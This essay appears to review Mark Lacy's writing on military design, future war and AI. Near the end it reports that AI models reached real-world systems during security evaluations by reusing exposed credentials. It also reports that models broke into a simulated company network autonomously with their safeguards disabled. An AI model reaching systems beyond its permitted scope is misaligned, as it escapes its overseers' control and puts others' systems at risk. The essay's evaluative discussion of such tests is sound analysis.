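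Öberg, who works at the Swedish Defence University, mainly studies military design. He traces it largely to Shimon Naveh, a retired Israeli general who thought armies planned too linearly. In conventional planning, staff officers fix an objective and work out the steps towards it. Design writers want soldiers to first question how they have understood the problem. In one version, a battalion assumes it knows very little about the area it has entered and tries several small experiments. Headquarters then gives resources to the most promising ones.

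Naveh borrowed terms from Deleuze and Félix Guattari, including "smooth" space, which he used to describe operating as if borders did not exist. American officers took up design from about 2006, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the US armed forces later wrote it into doctrine.

Ben Zweibelson's 2021 thesis, *A military design movement: Postmodern comedians of war*, is about a movement he belonged to. Öberg cites articles that Zweibelson published in 2011 as examples of design thinking, including its use of Deleuze and Guattari. The comedians of the subtitle are presumably the designers, who question habits that the rest of the organisation takes seriously.

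The short 2020 project on unconventional defence methods, which Prince led for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also seems to belong here. This is a guess, because Lancaster University's public record lists only the project's title, people, funder and dates.

### Öberg's warning and Lacy's answer

Öberg objects that military designers treat creativity as a goal, whereas Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, saw it as a means of coping with uncertainty. If breaking rules becomes a virtue, soldiers may break the rules that protect people. Öberg calls this "transgressive creativity" and fears that it could help justify future wars as design projects.

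Öberg's strongest example is the Israeli operation in Nablus, in the West Bank, where soldiers moved through the city by blasting holes in the walls of houses. They sometimes locked families in one room for days, often without water, food or medicine. One officer said enthusiastically that the method had let the army "interpret the whole space differently". Öberg thinks words such as "experiment" hide the people soldiers experiment on. He also finds the designers less original than they claim, because they keep standard planning terms such as "centre of gravity" and reduce a society to a system with parts to target.

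Öberg's evidence is limited because real plans are usually secret, so he relies mainly on manuals, doctrine and articles. He concedes that design may have had only a limited influence on war and that its results in the field are hard to verify.

In *(Re)Designing Security and War?*, Lacy (2023) accepts Öberg's warning but wants a wider inquiry. According to the article's abstract, Öberg's concern is shared by critical designers and by the military designers themselves, who are becoming known as the Archipelago of Design. The two groups have different aims, but both think traditional institutions need outside collaborators to make sense of an uncertain future. Lacy asks scholars to remain vigilant while studying how organisations of many kinds use creative methods, and to consider whether IR should also be more open to collaboration.

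The call for more research is a fair reply to a critic who worked mostly from documents. Lacy is well placed to do that research because he apparently supervised Zweibelson, though this also makes him less of an outsider than Öberg. The appeal to openness is weaker, because Öberg had already noted that design writers want civilians and local people on their planning teams, and saw this as a way of drawing those people into the military's view of the problem. Lacy would need to show that such collaborators can change or stop a plan.

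Military designers' worries about going too far also offer little protection, since the designers would be judging their own conduct. Lacy's answer, as the abstract presents it, is about designers and academics, and gives no role to people like the families in Nablus, whose safety a critical scholar would normally ask about first.

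## Future war and artificial intelligence

Lacy published *Theorising Future Conflict: War Out to 2049* in December 2023. The book is part of the Routledge series he edits and has a chapter on artificial intelligence. Five months later, he looked ahead to 2074 in an open-access journal article.

### War out to 2049

The date 2049 seems to come from both the film *Blade Runner 2049* and a suggestion, which Lacy (2023) takes from the US Department of Defense, that China will become a world-shaping military power in that year, the centenary of the People's Republic.

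Lacy expects arms races in drones, robotics, AI and quantum computing, and thinks that problems familiar from the history of war will continue to shape how states use these technologies. He rejects both the film's picture of 2049, a dystopia produced by climate change and AI, and the idea that a "civilising process" will have removed violence from human life by then. The phrase comes from the sociologist Norbert Elias. One of Lacy's chapter titles, "The Battle Angels of Our Better Nature", looks like a joke about Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence has declined over the centuries.

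The book is organised around three tendencies: the impure, the granular and the machinic. The publisher's description names them without defining them, but their meaning is fairly clear from the chapter titles.

The "impure" covers conflict that mixes war with crime, business and spying, and its two chapters are about sub-threshold conflict and cyberwar. The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank is a good example. Lacy and Prince discussed it in 2018 as a case of poor security, but Lacy later cited it as North Korea's work, which would make it both a bank robbery and an act of state.

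The granular refers to the small scale at which armies and police can now watch or attack, down to a single street, building or person. For example, a drone can follow one man for weeks to learn his routine. The machinic covers robots and AI that take over work soldiers used to do, such as a drone that keeps flying towards its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

These are better understood as features of a conflict than as kinds of war. If a government paid a criminal gang to send a self-guiding drone after one exiled politician, the attack would have all three features.

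Lacy's chapter on AI is titled "The Great Accelerator?". Neither its text nor an abstract seems to be openly available, so his argument can only be inferred from the title. He may ask whether AI speeds up war, as Virilio thought earlier machines had, and the question mark suggests some doubt.

### Control and its limits until 2074

Lacy (2024) set out his views at more length in *The future of control/The control of the future*. He wrote it for the fiftieth anniversary of the *Review of International Studies*, which asked contributors about the next fifty years.

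Lacy begins with what states want and returns to Deleuze's idea of the society of control. Deleuze thought that cameras, sensors and networks were removing the old limits on how much of a population a government could watch. Lacy thinks governments want such control because citizens who feel too unsafe may start to look for a different regime. Citizens mostly go along with it. They accepted tracking during the pandemic, and they buy devices that record them because the devices are convenient and attractive, a point he first made about museum exhibits in 2008.

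An official from 1824 or 1924 would recognise most of the dangers a modern government lists, such as crime, sabotage and epidemics. Lacy thinks the official would be more surprised by how many actors can now cause them. Elon Musk's companies can affect a war, and armed groups can disrupt world shipping with drones.

Much of this activity is sub-threshold, meaning it stops short of open war. Open war between nuclear powers is too dangerous, so they use hacking, disinformation and economic pressure, which are hard to trace and therefore hard to deter. Mark Galeotti, a writer on Russian security, calls this the "weaponisation of everything" and finds it almost reassuring, since he would rather face "disconcerting memes" than nuclear missiles. Lacy replies that people trapped in Gaza or Ukraine will find little to like about what Galeotti calls a "permanent, bloodless war".

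Lacy describes both places as "liminal" zones, at the edges of great-power competition. Ukraine fits this description awkwardly, because a nuclear power invaded it openly with a large army. The theory can explain why Russia and the United States haven't fought each other, but it is much less informative about how destructive the wars at the edges may become. Lacy also admits that a series of miscalculations could cause a catastrophic war, but he takes that possibility "out of the equation" for the rest of the argument, which is a large omission over a span of fifty years.

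Lacy then draws on Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism. She argues that new weapons used to come from closed systems, which needed the money and expertise of a state. Under open technological innovation, individuals and small groups can adapt powerful technology and combine it in ways nobody planned for. Her examples include swarms and self-driving truck bombs. Cronin thinks better defences and regulation can manage the danger. Lacy is less sure, and asks, without trying to answer, what someone in 2074 might do in a home laboratory with equipment from a local shop and AI in place of university training.

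States will also have more places to police, which Lacy calls the "weaponisation of everywhere". Melting ice opens the Arctic to rivalry, robots can reach the deep sea, and more countries and companies operate in space. He also includes virtual cities that don't exist yet, and the human body and brain, which drugs and implants may open to attack. Older weaknesses will remain in these new places. He quotes an analyst who thinks the weakest point of a space system may be its scientists and engineers. In 2015, he and his co-authors made a similar point about sailors.

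Lacy worries that a state trying hard to prevent one failure of control may create another. The first would resemble David Cronenberg's film *Crimes of the Future*, in which human bodies mutate and new businesses grow up around them that no government can regulate. The second would resemble Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

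All of this assumes the state still has territory to control. After the wars and slumps of the modern period, governments tried to rebuild what they had lost. Lacy, following the French sociologist Bruno Latour, asks what happens if some territory is lost permanently because no technical fix can stop a state "disappearing into desert or sea". He doesn't think collapse is inevitable, and allows that geoengineering or AI might repair some of the damage. But he thinks politics may have to turn from managing growth to keeping the planet habitable, and that neither liberalism nor Marxism is much help with that.

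Here Lacy returns to the quarrel with realists from his first book, which he cites in a note. He now argues that climate change could destroy the ground on which the powers compete. A realist could still reply that the great powers would survive, because the states most likely to vanish under the sea are small islands like Tuvalu. Lacy would need to show how a great power might lose so much that its rivals would have to rethink their strategy, but he offers novels and general projections instead.

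### What Lacy says about AI

In the article, Lacy predicts that AI will let states and companies learn new things from the enormous amounts of data they already collect through surveillance, at the scale of a city, a country or possibly the planet. He also writes that small groups may use AI to cause events "that previously only a state could produce".

Lacy also asks which jobs will be left for people in 2074. His picture of the danger comes from William Gibson's novels, in which robots and AI have made much of the population redundant and the rich keep these people at a safe distance, without even needing to exploit them. He reports that some expect a new capitalism to solve the problem with social policy and others expect something closer to what Marx predicted, but he doesn't choose between the two views.

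Lacy's last remark is that states, which have long had to balance liberty against security, will increasingly have to balance innovation and commercial interest against safety as they deal with AI. He doesn't say where the balance should lie or who should set it.

Lacy gives one sentence to the fear that AI will develop and pursue its own interests. He attributes it to "some more apocalyptic commentators", refers readers to a magazine article by the novelist Bruce Sterling, and moves on to cyberwar without accepting or disputing the fear. Nearly everywhere else in his own article, AI is a tool that governments, companies or criminals use.

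This leaves out a good deal, because an AI system can do harm its operators didn't intend whether or not it has interests. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Virilio's idea of the accident is a natural way to think about such cases, and it is odd that Lacy doesn't apply it to AI here.

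### Science fiction as modelling

Nobody can test a forecast about 2074 for decades. Lacy also often writes only that something "might" happen, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against his claims.

Lacy accepts in the article that it is risky to predict particular events or inventions, and he called the first chapter of the 2023 book "A Mug's Game". He instead defends his use of science fiction with an idea from the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, that speculative fiction is a way of "modelling" the future. A writer changes something about the world and works out how people might behave. This gives scholars new terms and scenarios, and lets them discuss possibilities that university researchers are reluctant to touch.

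One of Lacy's examples is *Leave the World Behind*, a 2023 film about an attack that causes chaos without landing troops. As part of the attack, someone takes control of Tesla cars remotely and crashes them into one another to block the roads. The film could prompt a transport official to consider who could send a command to every car of one make, even if the official doesn't find the plot believable.

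The defence works better for finding questions than for deciding which of them deserve money and attention. Other people can change the inputs of a scientific model and run it again, whereas a film has one outcome, which its makers chose because it made a good story. Good stories about the future tend to be frightening. Lacy notices that films may be "compounding our anxiety", but most of the ones he discusses are dystopias. A vivid film can exaggerate a threat in the way he and Prince warned about in 2018.

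Writers also disagree about the pace of technological change. *Thinking about the future of war*, a book chapter on AI and war, opens by remarking that futurists make bold claims, and cites a European Parliament report that warned against overemphasising the speed of change. Lacy expects acceleration overall, but allows for slower periods.

Only part of the article is modelling. Lacy thinks AI has already begun to give small groups the powers of states, and there is now some evidence on this.

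### Small groups and the powers of states

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break in by themselves. Earlier in 2026, a model had completed an attack on one of the institute's small, weakly defended networks for the first time. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

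GPT-6.2 Astra got into the network on all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

This supports Lacy on an important point. Expertise used to be one of the harder things for an attacker to acquire, and here the model supplied it. The result also weakens an objection to the 2015 report on shipping, since attacking a ship might no longer require expertise.

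However, the institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was also a company, and skilled criminals broke into company networks long before AI, so breaking into one cheaply is not the same as having the powers of a state. A better comparison for state power would be the Stuxnet attack on Iran.

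How much the missing safeguards matter depends on who can get a model without them. Cronin's distinction between open and closed doesn't quite fit here, because she had states in mind, while OpenAI's best models are closed by a company. Small groups can rely only on models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from those. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in hacking. It later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether downloadable models would match the most recent advances.

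Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Martin reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on security, had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI. It said attackers were becoming faster and more persistent at lower cost, partly because of cheap, capable open models. But the agency also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

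The agency's head, Richard Horne, had made a similar point earlier that month. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne blames old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale.

Lacy's claim is therefore about half right so far. AI has made attacks cheaper, and the best models can do work that until recently needed a skilled team. But the attackers the NCSC describes are mostly doing familiar things faster, and nothing in this evidence shows a small group doing what only a state could do before. That could change quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations after the Zero Energy result to reassess their resilience now.

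### The Canadian project and the textbook

According to his Lancaster University profile, Lacy is part of a group studying the risks and opportunities of generative AI for military organisations. Canada's Department of National Defence funds the work, and the profile links to a survey called "Adaptive Edge".

The project's name matches that of a Canadian government grant. According to National Defence's *Adaptive Edge*, the department gave $50,000 to the Archipelago of Design, the network of military designers Lacy had written about in 2023. The money was for workshops in which defence professionals, academics and AI experts would experiment with generative AI. The grant ran from January 2024 to January 2025, so the profile is probably out of date in calling the project current.

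There seem to be no published results from the workshops or the survey. That is a pity, because the project was a chance to try the collaboration Lacy had recommended in his reply to Öberg. Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether the academics changed anyone's mind about the risks or mainly helped officers find uses for the software.

His next book, *Future Warfare: An Introduction*, is due on 11 January 2027. It has 290 pages in three parts, which move from modern war to "postmodern" war to "the fog of future war". Topics include quantum warfare, space, drones, psychological warfare, climate change and AI. Each chapter has scenarios for students to discuss, and the book ends with a project in which readers design a wargame.

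Akademibokhandeln lists Lacy as the author, but he is more likely the editor and may well have written some of the chapters. The endorsements on the same page refer to his "fellow authors" and to chapters by "leading global experts", and the description mentions work by academic researchers and security analysts.

In their endorsements, Öberg calls the book "unique and highly relevant", and Colonel Perry Bishop of the British Army praises it for helping readers understand future conflict rather than predict it. Lacy's case for scenarios is probably strongest in the classroom, where even a scenario that turns out wrong can teach students to question plans that others base on it.

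The book's working title was "Future wars and Global Politics: Critical Perspectives". The final title omits "critical", perhaps because the publisher also wants to sell it to soldiers.
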